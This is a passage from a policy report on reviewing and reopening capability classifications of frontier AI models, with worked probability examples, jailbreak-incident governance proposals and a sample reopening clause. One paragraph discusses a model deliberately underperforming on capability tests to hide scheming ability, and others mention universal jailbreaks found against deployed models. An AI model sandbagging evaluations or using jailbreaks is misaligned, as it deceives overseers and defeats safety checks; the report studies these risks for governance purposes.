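Here k is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n is the equivalent number of independent judges. With the panel's correlation of 0.39, n cannot exceed about 2.6, no matter how many similar judges are added.

Using a different AI model as the grader may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point) did not eliminate their shared errors. These figures come from grading tasks, so they would not apply exactly to tests on practice networks.

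Capability tests can share flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. The reviewers questioned whether the evaluations were independent, since several tested overlapping abilities. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance. A model hiding its abilities could do badly on every test, so more tests of the same kind would add little evidence.

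Different tests can also miss the same risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the risks that EU rules cover. It found that only 0.02% of the material it counted concerned offensive cyber ability, and none concerned evading human oversight. A developer could run its model through all of these benchmarks and learn almost nothing about either risk.

### A model first classified too low

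Suppose instead that the first test is negative. The probability that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 5%, so the company releases it without a filter. Later the authority runs an independent test, which is positive. The probability of danger rises to 31%, which is high enough to justify the filter.

A positive retest after a negative test leaves the same 31% chance that the model is dangerous as a negative retest after a positive test, because the order of the results doesn't affect the calculation. But many procedures would treat the two cases differently. An authority that had to prove the model more likely dangerous than not would fail, because 31% is below one half. A rule that kept every classification until a long review ended would leave the model without a filter during the review, at an expected harm of three times the filter's cost.

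Repeated testing can also mislead the authority. If it ran five independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 10% false positive rate, there would be a 41% chance of at least one false positive. The authority should therefore disclose its negative results along with any positive one, unless the positive result is a verified break-in to a real, defended network.

### When an error cannot be undone

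Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an irreversible decision requires more caution if the decision-maker may learn something useful by waiting. For example, preserving a wilderness leaves open the option of developing it later, but developing it destroys the wilderness permanently. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the action is irreversible, and the delay offers a chance to learn more.

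Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in this sense, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose the company wants to publish after two negative retests, when the chance of danger is 9%, and would gain only by saving the filter's cost of 10. The expected net gain from publishing now would be 1.

The company could instead wait for a third independent test. This test has an 84% chance of being negative, which would lower the chance of danger to about 2%, and the company would then publish. If the test is positive, the chance of danger rises to 44% and the company keeps the filter. The expected gain from waiting is about 6.6, so waiting is better unless the delay causes a loss of more than about 5.6.

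If the company hosts the model on its own computers, it has much less reason to wait for the third test. It can switch off the filter after the second retest, run the third test, and restore the filter if the result is positive. This works only if the company can restore the filter. *Real Option AI* (2025), a study of AI releases as investment decisions, lists documented rollback systems and kill switches among the possible signs that a change is reversible. But restoring the filter doesn't undo an attack that somebody carried out while it was off. If one such attack could do most of the harm, the company should wait for the third test even with a hosted model.

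Waiting to publish a model's weights can have serious downsides. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which defenders get access to a model before its weights become public. Its calculation subtracts a loss for each year of delay and the harm that occurs before release, since attackers may acquire similar abilities elsewhere. If nobody intends to run a third test, the company also learns nothing by waiting. An agreement that delays the publication of weights should therefore also arrange and fund the tests that could permit publication.

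The same reasoning can sometimes favour the developer. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses its link to later work on business investment, which also found value in waiting before spending money irreversibly. The OECD gives equipment with only one use as an example of such spending. If a safeguard needs a monitoring system that the developer could not use for anything else, the authority might first accept a cheaper temporary restriction and require the system only after a second test.

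### CNAS's proposals for incidents

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a standing process for such incidents in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try the attack on other developers' models. They would then assess how severe the attack is, share the information across the government, and decide what to publish.

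Their assessment would consider how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The government would match its response to the severity, with options ranging from a patch, to restricting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off the public. It could also help likely targets improve their defences, which would be useful even if officials had misjudged the model.

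Testing other models would have directly addressed the main disagreement in June. If CAISI had repeated Anthropic's comparison and got the same results, officials would have had to treat the Amazon bypass as unlocking abilities that were already available. If the other models had failed, Anthropic would have lost its best argument.

CNAS also wants monthly meetings with developers on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because this can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. An agreement written in January on the assumption that filters were hard to defeat could have been out of date by spring.

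The proposal sets no deadline for the process and no conditions under which the government would have to lift a restriction. CNAS says the process would inform the government's decisions without making them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so after an order like the one in June, it would be checking its own department's decision. The process would be a good way to start a review, but a developer would want a body other than CAISI to complete it.

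### What a reopening clause needs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the threshold rules in company safety frameworks *if-then commitments*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits Karnofsky with the general formula that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place. This formula doesn't cover what should happen if the model turns out never to have had capability X.

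The required response can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would halt development when their safeguards were inadequate. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, categorizes the trigger for a commitment separately from the action a result requires. A reopening clause needs to state both the trigger and the required action.

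For the *trigger*, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends an aviation standard, DO-330, as a template. The standard defines which changes to a software tool require the applicant to qualify it again, and the applicant has to prove which kind of change it has made. An AI agreement could similarly list as triggers a new version of the model, a contradictory test result, and a serious fault in an earlier test. The developer would also have to announce new versions. None of the contracts examined in *Auditing a Moving Target* required notice of changes to a specific model.

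The *standard of proof* should follow from the agreed threshold. In the example, the developer has to bring the chance of danger below 10%, and the authority only has to show it is above 10%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that more serious consequences require stronger evidence. The parties can avoid arguing about probabilities during a dispute by translating the threshold into a number of tests beforehand.

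They should also specify what makes a test good enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that regulators who rely on contaminated or saturated benchmarks may approve systems whose abilities differ from what the scores imply. If contamination made the test in the example flag 40% of harmless models instead of 10%, a positive result would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 33%.

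Agreement between graders is a useful minimum requirement, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cautions that reliable scores may still measure the wrong thing. Using human experts as graders also doesn't guarantee that a test is reliable. The paper cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists barely agreed about the safety of AI answers on mental health.

The clause needs an independent tester because each side has a reason to favour one result. GovAI notes that a developer with an escape clause based on marginal risk is tempted to claim that it would add very little risk, even when that is false. The tester needs access to the original data, or it may repeat a mistake without noticing.

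The parties have to decide whether the filter runs during the *interim period*, while the tester works. In the example, it should run, because the chance of danger is 31% whichever side asked for the review. They could limit the burden on users by exempting security staff whose identity the company has verified. A *deadline* keeps the interim period short. *Relief* should cover only the commitments that depend on the failed premise, so a company that wins a review of its filter would still have to give government testers access to its next model.

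### A sample clause

A short clause for the invented case might read:

In this agreement, only the duty to run the filter depends on the claim that the model can break into at least a quarter of ordinary, defended company networks without human help. Either party may start a review by submitting a new test result that contradicts the current classification and disclosing every other test of the claim that it has run. A laboratory approved by both parties then repeats the submitted test. If it cannot reproduce the result, the earlier classification stands. If it can, it runs a final test with different networks, software and graders. If the final test supports the claim, the developer must run the filter. Otherwise, the duty ends. The laboratory must report within 30 days, and during the review the developer must run the filter and must not publish the model's weights. A party that obstructs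 the review loses it.

Suppose first that the original test was positive but the model is harmless. The company runs the filter and later submits a negative retest. The laboratory reproduces this result, which leaves the chance of danger at 31%. The filter stays on during the review. If the final test is negative, the chance falls to 9% and the duty ends within a month. The laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging the harmless model, in which case the company keeps paying for a useless filter until it finds new evidence.

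If the original test missed a dangerous ability, the company will have released the model without a filter. When the authority submits a positive result, the filter goes on immediately. If the final test is also positive, the estimated chance of danger rises to 78% and the filter stays. But the final test has a 20% chance of missing the ability, in which case the filter comes off a dangerous model. If the authority's result was a false positive, the laboratory will probably fail to reproduce it and the filter will come off.

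The clause works only if the company has a working filter ready, since a company that never built one couldn't switch it on in a day. The agreement should therefore require the company either to keep a filter ready or to restrict access until it has one. The clause also does nothing about weights that the company published before the review began, so the agreement would need a separate rule for those, such as a third negative test before publication.

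The 30-day limit may also be too short to test a difficult ability well. The sample clause doesn't specify what happens if the laboratory is late and neither party is to blame. With a 31% chance of danger, the filter should probably stay on, but the authority could then benefit from having approved a slow laboratory. The parties could name a second laboratory in advance.

An American or British authority probably could not bind itself to this procedure in an emergency, but it could promise to give written reasons whenever it departed from the laboratory's finding.
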